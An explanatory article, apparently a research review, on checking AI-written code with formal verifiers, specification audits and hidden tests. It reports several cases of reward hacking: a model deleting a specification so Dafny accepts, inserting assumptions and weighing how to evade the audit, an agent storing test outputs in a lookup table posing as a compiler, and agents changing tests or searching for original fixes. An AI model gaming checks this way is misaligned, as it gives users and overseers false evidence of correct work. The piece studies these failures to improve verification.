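For tasks where the model writes only annotations, the researchers also test intermediate steps. They use the verifier to check whether the model's annotations are strong enough to prove those from a known proof, which the model hasn't seen. They add each hidden annotation to the program as a separate assertion rather than as a loop invariant, because the verifier would assume an invariant at the start of each pass and use it in its own proof.

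The full score is the obligation ratio, minus 1 point if the specification comparison fails, minus 3 points if the model assumed something it should have proved, and plus 2 points if the program verifies and passes the audit. This gives the following ranking.

| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof that passes the audit | 2 to 3 |
| Incomplete proof that passes the audit | 0 to 1 |
| Program that verifies after a change to the specification | −1 to 0 |
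| No submission | −1.5 |
| Program with an added assumption in place of a proof | −2 or lower |

An honest partial proof therefore always scores at least as well as a dishonest complete one. Because added assumptions score low, a model also scores higher by submitting nothing than by assuming the result.

The audit is necessary because Dafny can report success on a program whose specification has been removed. In one logged run, the model submitted such a program, which was almost empty, and Dafny accepted it. The audit reduced the score to −0.6, and on the next attempt the model restored the original text and found a real proof.

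In another run, the task was impossible. The method had to return an integer whose square lies strictly between two given bounds, and for some bounds, such as 4 and 8, no such integer exists. The model worked this out and filled the gap with an assumption. Dafny reported success, but the audit lowered the score to −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a different form of assumption would get past the check.

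### Results of the training

Ma and colleagues tested the trained models on tasks they had kept out of the training set. For real software they used SWE-Proof, which pairs each of 500 issues from SWE-bench Verified with a Nagini program that captures the behaviour the fix requires. Its specifications have a median length of 117 lines, compared with 16 in DafnyBench. The results for their largest model, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6, were as follows.

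| Benchmark | What the model writes | Held-out tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Annotations only | 129 | 67.4% | 76.7% |
| DafnyBench | Code and annotations | 124 | 66.1% | 93.5% |
| SWE-Proof | Annotations only | 58 | 3.1% | 68.8% |
| SWE-Proof | Code and annotations | 109 | 56.3% | 100% |

The results for code and annotations come from two models. A second model, trained only to write annotations, rewrites the proof in each submission, and the better version counts toward the results. The main model alone reached 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

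The obligation ratio made a large difference when the model wrote the code. The model reached 93.5% on DafnyBench with the ratio and 71.0% with a pass-or-fail score under otherwise identical settings. When it wrote only annotations, the two scores led to results just two tasks apart, 75.2% and 76.7%. Training the model to imitate finished proofs lowered its success at writing code and annotations to 53.2%, below where it started. Ma and colleagues suggest that a finished proof doesn't show a model what to do when its current attempt is failing.

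The SWE-Proof percentages cannot be shares of 109 or 58 tasks, because no whole number of tasks out of either total gives 56.3% or 3.1%. They do fit a set of 32 tasks, with one result rising from 18 tasks to all 32 and the other from 1 to 22, although the paper describes an evaluation on every held-out task. If the set had 32 tasks, a perfect result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 9%.

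The researchers also picked the best version of each model by its success on the same held-out tasks. They tested a version every five training steps, so the published figure is the highest of many noisy measurements. This selection could account for a few points, but probably not for a gain of 27.

Three further benchmarks give cleaner evidence because they played no part in training or selection. All three use verified versions of the HumanEval tasks. When writing both code and annotations, the trained models improved from 67.9% to 92.4% in Dafny, from 40.7% to 54.4% in Nagini and from 17.2% to 36.6% in Verus. The model tested on Verus had trained only on Dafny, and its success rate doubled even though 70% of its turns contained no executable action. Ma and colleagues attribute those turns to trouble with Rust and Verus syntax. As in the VeriFast study, much of the difficulty came from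 unfamiliarity with the tool.

### Verified programs with unresolved patches

A proof about a SWE-Proof program doesn't fix the software project that the program describes, so in a further experiment the model also had to edit the project's real code. Each submission contained a Nagini program, which the verifier checked, and a patch, which was checked by the project's own tests. The model didn't see these tests.

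With the second model's help, the number of issues that the patches resolved rose from 65 to 79 out of 109 (59.6% to 72.5%). The share of Nagini programs that verified rose from 76.1% to a peak of 88.1%. A single measurement has a standard error of about four percentage points, but resolved issues rose fairly steadily over eight measurements. Without the second model, the best result was 68.8%, up from 62.4%, and there was no clear trend.

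At the final measurement, 95 Nagini programs verified and 79 patches passed, so for at least 16 issues the model had a verified program and a failing patch. This can happen because the check does not connect the program to the patch. Suppose an issue asks a web library to reject invalid port numbers. The model can write a small Nagini function that recognises valid ports and prove it correct. Its patch may still miss one of the places where the library reads a port, or break another feature. The proof remains valid in either case because it does not cover the library's code.

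The experiment also doesn't show that writing proofs helps a model fix software. The training score included the project's test results, which could have improved the patches on their own, and the paper reports no run with the tests alone.

### Whether a fixed validator can keep working

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed validator can guide a model's training indefinitely. Any validator checks only an approximation of what people want, because people often cannot state all their requirements until they see a result that violates one. Training rewards the model for whatever the validator accepts, including results that pass without doing what people want. As the model becomes more capable, it finds more of these results, so the validator must change too.

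In training tasks built from real software projects, the team found tests that didn't match the request. Some checked behaviour unrelated to the description, and others required the code to reproduce a typo. These defects were much more common in tasks that a model never solved, so some of its apparent failures may have been correct solutions that the tests rejected.

The evidence on exploitation comes from training an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, on tasks graded by tests. The team logged the model's actions and looked for suspicious ones, such as searching the internet for the original fix or changing the tests. It then trained one version with a penalty for these shortcuts and one without, and evaluated both on SWE-bench Verified.

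| | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without a detected shortcut | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 41.4% | 0.7% |
| Passed the tests in total | 77.8% | 65.7% |

The version without the penalty scored 12 points higher on the tests, but more than half of its successes involved a shortcut. Late in training, its rate of success without shortcuts fell sharply even though its total success rate could still rise, so a developer who watched only the test results would have missed the decline.

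These are a company's measurements of its own unreleased model. The monitor that detects shortcuts is also the one used to penalise them in training, and any shortcut it misses would count as a legitimate success, so the true rate may be higher than 0.7%. A model that copies the original fix from the internet ruins the task as training but may well submit correct code, so a detected shortcut doesn't necessarily mean that the tests accepted a wrong program.

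*The Verification Horizon* also cites Rice's theorem to support its argument, which is about the gap between a stated property and what people want. But the theorem concerns whether a procedure can decide a stated property for every program, and the gap would exist even if every property were decidable.

None of the team's experiments used a formal verifier, and the integrity audit addresses part of the argument. The specification comparison checks a submission against a known text, so a more capable model has no new way to evade it unless the comparison has a bug. Find's three postconditions allow exactly one result for each input. A sound verifier will therefore reject any program that can return a wrong result, however long the model has trained against the postconditions, provided that the specification is intact and the proof contains no unproved assumptions.

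The search for forbidden assumptions is more vulnerable because, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, it is only as strong as its list of known constructs. Before training, between 10% and 45% of submissions on DafnyBench failed the audit, depending on the model. After training, the share fell to almost zero for the largest model. That model may have stopped cheating, but an undetected trick would produce the same figures. The model that looked for another way to phrase its assumption shows how such a trick might arise. The Qwen team's advice applies here, and someone would have to keep inspecting accepted programs and extending the list.

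The audit cannot help if the specification is wrong. Bursuc and colleagues checked a random sample of the programs that had passed in their vericoding benchmark and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original. The proofs were valid, but where a weak specification allowed a trivial solution, the models sometimes gave one. Such a solution would earn the full 3 points in Ma and colleagues' training. A model that added a missing postcondition would fail the audit, because the comparison rejects any change to the specification.

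## Audits of the specifications behind verified programs

Suppose someone deletes the third postcondition of Find, which says that *x* does not occur before the returned position. This method then verifies:

```
method Find(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n: int)
  ensures 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures n < a.Length ==> a[n] == x
{
  n := a.Length;
}
```

A specification is weak if some unwanted program also satisfies it. Suppose we delete the only postcondition in Find's specification that rules out a method that always reports *x* as absent. That method and the correct version of Find both satisfy the shortened specification, so the user can't tell from a successful verification which one they have.

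Most of the benchmarks above supplied the specification. A user who has only a request in ordinary language needs the model to write the specification too. Audits check whether the specification matches the request.

### Verified programs with no postcondition

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single verification rate mixes up three levels of success. At the first, the verifier accepts the program. At the second, the program has a postcondition tied to the specification. At the third, the specification agrees with what the user asked for. A method that should return the largest number in a list shows how a program can reach the second level but not the third (simplified from their example):

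```
predicate MaxCorrect(s: seq<int>, m: int) { m >= 0 }

method Max(s: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  ensures MaxCorrect(s, m)
{
  m := 0;
}
```

The postcondition refers to MaxCorrect, a predicate (a named condition that is either true or false). MaxCorrect allows any number that isn't negative, so Dafny verifies the method even though it returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. Without its "ensures" line, the method would not even reach the second level, because Dafny would still check properties such as termination but would have no claim about the result to prove.

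Their check for the second level applies to pipelines that keep the specification in a separate file. A method passes if at least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from that file. The check inspects only the program's text, which takes less than a hundredth of a second.

They applied it to a pipeline from *Dafny as Verification-Aware Intermediate Language for Code Generation* (2025), in which a model writes a program in Dafny, and Dafny verifies it and then translates it into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks.

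| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Verified | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of verified programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of verified programs that passed the check | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the verified programs had no postcondition at all.

The model followed its instructions, which never asked for postconditions. The example in the prompt is a method without postconditions, followed by a main program that lists expected results. Dafny assumes those results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to using the verification rate as a measure, not to the pipeline.

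Their check can also be wrong in both directions. It rejects "ensures r == 2 * x" because that postcondition names no predicate, even though it determines the result completely, and it accepts a predicate that is always true. The 94.7% is more informative than the 1.9% because it doesn't depend on how a pipeline organises its files. It doesn't mean that the code was bad, however. About 93% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests, though the proofs added almost nothing to that evidence.

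Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own pipeline, in which separate agents plan the program, write the Dafny specification, write the code and prove it. The pipeline requires every verified component to pass the postcondition check, and Dafny translates the result into Rust. On 208 problems from MBPP, 1,080 of 2,080 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 124 of those programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests. On 687 LeetCode problems, 1,545 of 6,870 attempts produced a fully verified program, and 229 of those programs (14.82%) failed hidden tests.

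These failures could have come from a poor specification, a bug in Dafny's translation into Rust, a parsing error in the code that passes inputs to the program, or a mismatch between verified components. A test may also have the wrong expected answer, or the program may run out of time or memory. The published totals don't separate these causes, so the two percentages are upper limits on how often a poor specification led to a failed test.

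### Running a postcondition on known outputs

Hidden tests run the code, so they miss a weak specification when the code is correct. *VeriContest* (Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 946 programming-contest problems in Rust, tests the postcondition directly. Its Post2Exe check turns the postcondition into a small program that returns true or false, then runs it on correct and incorrect outputs.

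Find shows how this works. For the array [7, 3] and *x* = 7, the only right output is position 0.

| Output | Bounds | Match | No earlier match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right) | true | true | true |
| 1 (wrong) | true | false | false |
| 2 (wrong) | true | true | false |

Together, the three postconditions accept 0 and reject the other two outputs. Without the third, the specification also accepts 2, which shows that it is too weak. If the postconditions had rejected 0, the test would have shown that the specification was too strict and excluded correct programs.

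VeriContest's end-to-end score requires a correct precondition, a postcondition that passes Post2Exe, working code and a valid proof. Vempaty and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 had the best previously published rate on the LeetCode problems, 5.51%, and that Claude Opus 4.7 reached 1.88% with one attempt per problem. Their pipeline, built on the same Claude model, reached 7.79%, but it had a different limit on attempts and repairs, so the comparison doesn't show that its design is better.

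Hidden tests missed many failures in the same experiment. Of the pipeline's LeetCode programs, 1,316 verified and passed the hidden tests, but only 535 of those (41%) met all the end-to-end requirements. The totals don't show how many of the other 781 had a weak postcondition.

Some specifications are hard to run as programs, for instance because they make a claim about infinitely many values. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead insert a concrete input and output into a Rocq specification and ask a language model to prove that the specification accepts them. Rocq checks the proof. A specification passes if the model can prove that it accepts every correct output and cannot prove that it accepts any incorrect output. On the 164 HumanEval problems, the best of six models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote 46 specifications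 that passed (28%).

This low rate reflects the difficulty of the proofs more than the quality of the specifications. Experts wrote and cross-checked specifications for the same 164 problems, and the best model could prove all the right outputs for only 50 (30%).

Tests of postconditions also don't detect faulty preconditions. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand a specification whose postcondition accepted every right output and rejected every wrong one, but whose precondition excluded every input the task required. No caller could properly use a method with that specification. Because the example was handwritten, it doesn't show how often models produce such specifications. They recommend separately measuring the share of required inputs that the precondition admits.

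### Searching for a second program that verifies

In another audit, called mutation, the auditor makes a small change to a verified program, such as adding one to a result, and runs the verifier on it with the same specification. If the changed program verifies and gives a different output for some valid input, the specification allows both outputs. Verification alone doesn't show this, because the change may have no effect on the output.

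*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that turns this idea into certificates that anyone can recheck with Dafny. The paper uses "weak" in a narrower sense than above. It calls a specification weak if it allows more than one output for some valid input, and strong if it allows exactly one for every valid input.

A certificate of weakness contains a second program that verifies against the unchanged specification, and an input for which the two programs return different results. One benchmark method calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance. The benchmark had labelled its specification strong, although the only postcondition is that the result is not negative. The tool replaced the method's entire body with "result := 0", which verified. For a ladder whose only rung is at height 463, with a maximum step of 1, the original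 returns 462 and the replacement returns 0.

A certificate of strength contains a method that calls the original twice with equal inputs and proves that the outputs agree. A simplified version for Find looks like this:

```
method FindTwice(a: array<int>, x: int) returns (n1: int, n2: int)
  ensures n1 == n2
{
  n1 := Find(a, x);
  n2 := Find(a, x);
}
```

Dafny verifies a call to Find using only Find's specification, not its code. It can therefore prove that *n1* equals *n2* only if the specification allows a single result. The three postconditions together ensure this. If the results differed, the smaller one would be below the length of the array, so the match postcondition would require *x* to be at that position. But the "no earlier match" postcondition for the larger result rules that out. Without that postcondition, the specification would allow the calls to return 0 and 2 when the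 array is [7, 3] and *x* is 7, so no proof would exist.

Dafny may fail to prove a true claim, so a failed proof that a specification is strong doesn't show that it is weak. DafnyCert therefore then searches for a certificate of weakness. It makes 12 kinds of change to the program, keeps the altered programs that verify, and runs them on up to 200 inputs that meet the precondition.

The tool produced certificates for 3,570 of 3,910 verified methods from two public benchmarks. Silva and colleagues completed four of the remaining certificates by hand, and an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 completed the other 336 for about $90. A separate program checks every certificate and rejects unproved assumptions, so nobody has to trust the agent.

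Of the specifications, 3,323 (85%) were weak. Verified software in general may have a very different rate, because most of these methods came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was instructed to write one strong and one weak specification per problem. Many of the weaknesses were crude. In a sample of 431 weak specifications, the tool could expose 69% just by replacing the method body with default return values.

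A strong specification can still be wrong. If Find's only postcondition were "ensures n == a.Length", it would allow exactly one output for every input, and a method that always reports *x* as absent would satisfy it. One specification in the other benchmark, Dafny-Synthesis, likewise determined a unique result that did not match the task's description. Conversely, a user who needs any position at which *x* occurs might accept a specification that allows several positions. Only the user can decide whether both outputs in the certificate are acceptable.

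Weak specifications also occur in larger systems that experts verified. *IronSpec* (Goldweber and colleagues, 2024) combines sanity checks, proofs about a specification, and mutation of the specification instead of the program. As Silva and colleagues recount, it found ten specification bugs in six verified Dafny systems, and each bug allowed an incorrect implementation to verify. They also describe an earlier case from IronFleet, a verified distributed system whose specification did not require it to carry out each request exactly once. Researchers disabled the code that discards duplicate requests, and the system still verified.

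### Specifications that copy a fault

A model that writes a specification while looking at the code may describe what the code does instead of what the user asked for. Suppose the code for Find searches from the far end and returns the last match. The model might then write this postcondition in place of "no earlier match":

```
  ensures forall j :: n < j < a.Length ==> a[j] != x
```

The faulty code satisfies the postcondition, which requires only that *x* not occur after the returned position, so the program verifies with a suitable loop invariant. Changing the program may not reveal the problem, because the specification tightly restricts the code to the wrong behaviour.

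Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 500 correct and 903 faulty human-written C programs for 500 contest problems. Three models wrote specifications from the problem description and a program, without knowing whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then checked each program against its specification. A faulty program should fail this check if the specification is faithful.

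| Model | Correct programs verified (of 500) | Faulty programs verified (of 903) | Of these, specification copied the fault | Of these, specification merely weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 73 | 83 | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 126 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 78 | 69 | 36 | 33 |

With all three models, the specification copied the fault more often than it was merely weak, though the margin for DeepSeek-v4-pro was only three programs. The researchers classified the specifications automatically by running each one on up to 40 tests, and these classifications agreed only moderately with human judgement. But when people classified a sample of 50 specifications per model, copied faults also outnumbered weak specifications, by 14 to 11, 19 to 6 and 15 to 10.

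Few programs verified, whether faulty or correct. Acceptance multiplied the odds that a program was correct by a ratio *t*/*f* of about 7 for GPT-5.5, 2 for DeepSeek-v4-pro and 1.6 for GPT-5.4-mini. A program verified against GPT-5.4-mini's specifications was therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than an unverified one. Rejection wasn't reliable evidence of a fault, since many specifications contained errors or were too hard to prove. Each model wrote specifications that the researchers classed as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

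Seeing the task description sometimes made verification harder. When the models saw only the code of the correct programs, 22.7% of the specifications verified, compared with 18.5% when they also saw the description. One problem asks for the number of cells in a shape that grows in steps. The description defines each shape from the previous one, while the code uses the formula 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. With the description, GPT-5.5 wrote a specification based on the steps, and the verifier could not prove that the formula satisfied it. With only the code, GPT-5.5 copied the formula into the specification, which verified immediately. The formula was correct, but an incorrect one copied in the same way would also have verified.

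Feedback didn't reliably correct this bias. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a version in which the model first works out the requirement from the description alone, then revises its specification for up to three rounds using Frama-C's messages. A model judge could stop the revisions even when verification failed. Across the three models, the share of faulty programs with a faithful specification rose from 25% to 29%. But GPT-5.5's count peaked after the first round and ended at 251, down from 256 before the revisions. Faulty code should fail verification, so a model that keeps revising until verification succeeds may discard a faithful specification.

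The study also compared formal verification with HoarePrompt, which has a language model describe the program's state at each step in plain language and then judge whether the code meets the requirement. On 557 of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones, a ratio of about 14. By that measure, the language model's acceptance was stronger evidence of correctness than a proof against GPT-5.5's own specification. HoarePrompt used more than four times as many tokens. The model was also judging code written by people, and earlier experiments found that models judge their own mistakes less well. The researchers turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have lowered the quality of the specifications.

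### What finite checks miss

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three audits by applying them to the same specifications. Five models in four pipelines wrote specifications and proofs for 762 Rust tasks, and Verus accepted 7,081 of the results. The researchers checked whether each specification was trivial (for example, always true), whether it gave the right verdict on known inputs and outputs, and whether Verus could prove it equivalent to a reference specification.

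Of the accepted specifications, 42.3% passed all three checks, 53.5% failed at least one, and the rest had incomplete results. But more than half of those that failed did so only because Verus could not prove a comparison with the reference, which doesn't show that the specification differs from it. For about 24% of the accepted specifications, there was stronger evidence of failure, either a concrete counterexample or a proof that the specification was trivial.

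In one example, a function was supposed to return the shortest list in a collection. The generated specification required the result to have the right length but did not require it to belong to the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the function to return [9].

Pipelines with higher acceptance rates did not consistently write better specifications. With GPT-4o, the AutoVerus pipeline had 77.0% of its results accepted, compared with 73.4% for the StarVerus pipeline. But Verus proved that 12.6% of AutoVerus's postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's. GPT-4o is an old model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but the comparison shows that a pipeline can gain acceptances by writing specifications that require less of the code.

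The tests on known inputs and outputs rejected 23.6% of the accepted specifications. Verus could prove equivalence to the reference for only 63.2% of those that passed every available test. To find out how many real differences the tests missed, Wang, Jiang and colleagues weakened 415 correct postconditions. The tests detected 334 (80%), including 90% of those with loosened conditions but only 73% of those with deleted conditions.

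Tests miss a deleted condition when they include no output that only that condition excludes. For Find, suppose the only wrong output in the tests is position 1 of [7, 3]. The match postcondition already rejects it, so the tests pass with or without the "no earlier match" postcondition. Adding output 2 would catch this deletion, but other deletions might need other examples. Passing any finite set of such tests therefore doesn't prove that a specification matches what the user wanted. The labels "right" and "wrong" also depend on someone's reading of the request, which may be mistaken.

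A proof that a specification is equivalent to a reference covers every input, but it doesn't show that the reference is correct. Wang, Jiang and colleagues used warning signs to select 61 of the 762 reference specifications, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. Because the sample was chosen for suspicious cases, it can't be used to estimate how common defects are. One reference, for a function that returns the smallest number in an array, did not require the result to be in the array. According to a comment in the code, the requirement was dropped when the specification was translated from Dafny. All 11 accepted specifications that models had written for the task included the requirement, and all had failed the comparison with the reference. After the researchers repaired the reference, Verus proved ten of the 11 equivalent to it.

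### Whether people need only read the specification

No automatic check can confirm that a specification matches what the user wanted, so a person has to judge that. Martin Kleppmann, a computer scientist, and Leonardo de Moura, one of the creators of Lean, argue that people need only read the specification, because a machine can check the code and the proof.

Yang and colleagues' argument is strongest when the specification is much simpler than the program, as in their example of a function that sorts every third element of a list and leaves the others in place. The specification requires that the output have the same elements as the input, that the elements at every third position be in order, and that the others not move. These conditions apply to any sorting algorithm a model might use, however complicated, and a reader can compare them with the request without looking at any code.

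Some evidence also suggests that people are fairly good at judging whether a specification captures its task. Human annotators made this judgment for Dafny-Synthesis, and their labels agreed with the certificates from Silva and colleagues for 198 of 218 methods (91%). About 10% of the specifications they labelled strong turned out to be weak. For VeriEquivBench, where a language model produced the labels, the figure was 70% among files with a single method.

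Specifications can be long, and they can be wrong. Those in SWE-Proof typically run to more than 100 lines, and a reader also has to understand every predicate they use. Writing specifications is slow even for small programs. Experts needed several person-weeks to prepare the 164 Rocq specifications for HumanEval, and Yang and colleagues warn that experts may still overlook subtle errors.

The Dafny-Synthesis labels also support this reply. Only 51 of the 218 specifications were weak, so labelling all 218 strong would have been right 77% of the time. The annotators missed 19 of the 51 weak ones (37%), although each file contained only one short method. A few of those 19 may be harmless, if the task allows several outputs. The bugs that IronSpec found are stronger evidence, because they were in systems that experts had written and verified.

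Reading the specification can replace much of the work of reading code and proofs, but it is not a dependable check on its own. Certificates of weakness could make the reviewer's job easier. A reviewer may not notice that Find lacks a postcondition, but can easily say whether Find should be allowed to return 2 when searching for 7 in [7, 3]. None of these studies measured how many more errors reviewers catch when they see such examples.

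## Hidden-test studies of coding agents

Coding agents mostly work on projects that have no formal specification, so their users rely on weaker validators: compilers, type checkers, linters (static analysers that flag likely mistakes and style violations) and, above all, test suites. The agent can usually read the tests and sometimes edit them. To measure how reliably passing the tests indicates correct code, researchers run the finished code on tests that the agent never saw.

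### What checks an agent's work in practice

Anthropic advises Claude Code users to give the agent a check it can run. Without one, the agent "stops when the work looks done", and the user has to find every mistake. The check can be a test suite, a build, a linter, a script that compares output with a stored example, or a screenshot.

OpenAI's similar advice for Codex includes asking the agent to write or update tests, run the right test suites, and check formatting and types. OpenAI requires formatting, lint, type and test checks whenever code changes in one of its own Python repositories. Projects can also add rules that no general tool covers. In an example from Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills*, a check rejects any database change that deletes a column without a step to fill in its replacement data.

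Anthropic also describes a "verifier subagent", a fresh session of the model that judges the work once the first session treats it as done. The fresh session doesn't inherit the assumptions behind the code, but its verdict still comes from a language model, and Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept their own wrong answers.

An agent that is allowed to edit tests can make a failing test pass by correcting the code or by changing the test. Suppose a test expects Find to return 0 when it searches for 7 in [7, 3], and the agent's version returns 2. The agent can fix Find or change the expected result to 2, and the final report of passing tests looks the same either way. Changing the test is sometimes right, because the user may have asked for new behaviour that makes the old expectation obsolete.

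### Visible and hidden tests in SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of an agent's code. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent has to build a complete system from a written description, starter code and visible tests. The reference implementations range from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

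Each visible test exercises one feature, while most hidden tests combine several. In the database task, for example, the visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately. A hidden test might run a query like this one:

```
SELECT d.name, COUNT(*)
FROM employees e JOIN departments d ON e.dept = d.id
GROUP BY d.name
HAVING COUNT(*) > 5;
```

The query lists the departments with more than five employees. An agent may have written separate code for each feature, leaving the grouping code unable to find *d.name*, a column from the joined table. That program passes the visible tests but fails this hidden test. The description requires features to work together, and the reference implementation passes both sets of tests, so a complete solution is possible.

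Zhao and colleagues define the gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed. They tested Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and the open-source agent OpenCode with several other models. An outer program called each agent repeatedly and selected which version of the code the agent should work on next. The Linear strategy always continues from the latest version. Autoresearch also follows a single chain but keeps the version that has passed the most visible tests. AIDE explores several branches and expands the one with the highest visible score.

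In most settings the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code had a gap of roughly 43 to 48 points between its visible and hidden scores under all three strategies. No strategy reliably produced a smaller gap than the others. Codex did best on the hidden tests with AIDE and had its largest gap with Autoresearch, whereas OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE.

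The gap was also larger on larger tasks. According to the paper's abstract, it grows by 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size. The body of the paper gives 27 points and applies that figure to the 90th percentile, the gap that only a tenth of runs exceed. A typical run may have a much smaller gap. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks below 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21). Most of the small tasks are in Python and nearly all of the large ones are in C, so some of the trend may come from the language or the kind of system.

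More search did not remove the gap. For Codex and Claude Code, the typical gap started small and grew in later steps, and the worst gaps often grew too. Longer search can improve the code, but it also gives the outer program more chances to find a version that passes the visible tests for the wrong reason.

In one run on the C compiler task, Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, GCC, and stored their outputs in a table of 2,900 lines. Its "compiler" worked roughly like this:

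```
method Compile(source: string) returns (program: string)
{
  var key := Hash(source);
  program := ProgramThatPrints(storedOutputs[key]);
}
```

The lookup table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. AIDE chose the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

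### Whether the gap measures reward hacking

Zhao and colleagues call the difference in scores the "reward hacking gap". Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure, and the lookup table is a clear case. But the same gap could also appear if an agent tried to build features that work together and did not succeed.

The paper gives considerable evidence for this second explanation, that combining features is hard. When the researchers inspected the generated programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many more features that failed to work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and Zhao and colleagues write that its failure was not deliberate reward hacking. Weaker models also had larger gaps between visible and hidden scores than stronger models with nearly the same visible scores. Difficulty combining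 features would explain this, although weaker models might also take more shortcuts.

The researchers also made some tests of combined features visible. If agents could combine features and merely lacked a reason to do so, the gap between visible and hidden scores should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database task, but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. The SQL improvement is hard to interpret because that task has only 11 hidden tests, so a fall of 26 points amounts to about three tests. Harder visible tests can also lower the visible score, which narrows the gap even if the code is no better.

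Another example is Claude's C Compiler, which was developed without SpecBench. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines of Rust under human supervision, with the help of GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 C programs. The table compares it with the other examples.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 |
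| Real compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Database with separate features | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

Claude's C Compiler handled over 97% of the valid programs that combine features. Almost all its failures were on invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. Zhao and colleagues count these failures as reward hacking too, because the development process optimised for the torture suite, which contains no such programs. A simpler description is that nobody had tested whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The compiler's gap cannot come from gaming SpecBench's visible tests, since its developers never used them.

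A low gap can also be misleading. Some runs on the compiler task had a gap of zero because the program did not work at all and failed both sets of tests.

The gap is therefore best read as the amount by which the visible score overstates the hidden one. A user deciding whether to accept the code may not care about the cause, but the remedy depends on it. Hiding or protecting tests helps against memorised answers but doesn't help an agent that can't make the features work together.

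An earlier version of the study, printed with the paper, tried self-critique as a remedy. Three models optimised GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the training speed of a whole AI model that used it. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel got faster and the training did not. (Some of these results may be innocent, because a faster kernel saves little if training spends most of its time elsewhere.)

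Without self-critique, 78.5% of results met that definition. When the model had a 15% chance after each step of reviewing its own history for signs of cheating, the share fell to 61.5%. It was 81.6% with a 10% chance and 79.9% with a 20% chance. Reviewing after every improvement in the visible score lowered the share to 59.1%, but on a second benchmark of algorithm problems the same rule raised it from 44.1% to 64.8%. These inconsistent results give little reason to rely on self-critique here.

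### More tests for the same programs

The effect of a stricter test suite is easier to see when the programs stay the same. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 1,640 HumanEval programs in which Vempaty and colleagues found so few postconditions. Of these programs, 92.6% passed the original tests and 77.4% passed HumanEval+, which has more tests for the same problems. HumanEval+ is part of EvalPlus, which Liu, Xia and colleagues introduced in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023).

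If every program that failed the stricter HumanEval+ tests was wrong, the original tests accepted 249 of 370 wrong programs, a false acceptance rate of 67%. Accepted code was still right 84% of the time because the model wrote mostly correct programs. The 67% figure is a rough estimate, since some of the failures may have other causes. The true rate is lower if some correct programs failed only the stricter tests, for example by exceeding a time limit. It is higher if some programs failed both sets only because of a faulty translation from Dafny to Python. HumanEval+ is larger than the original suite but still finite, so it may miss other errors.

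### Hidden tests that reject correct code

Stricter tests are better only if they check what the user asked for. In SWE-bench Verified, which several of the experiments above used, the model receives the text of an issue and the project's code. Its change must then pass hidden tests that developers wrote for the original fix.

In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company audited 138 of these tasks, which its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138:

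| Flaw | Share of audited tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other flaws | 5.1% |

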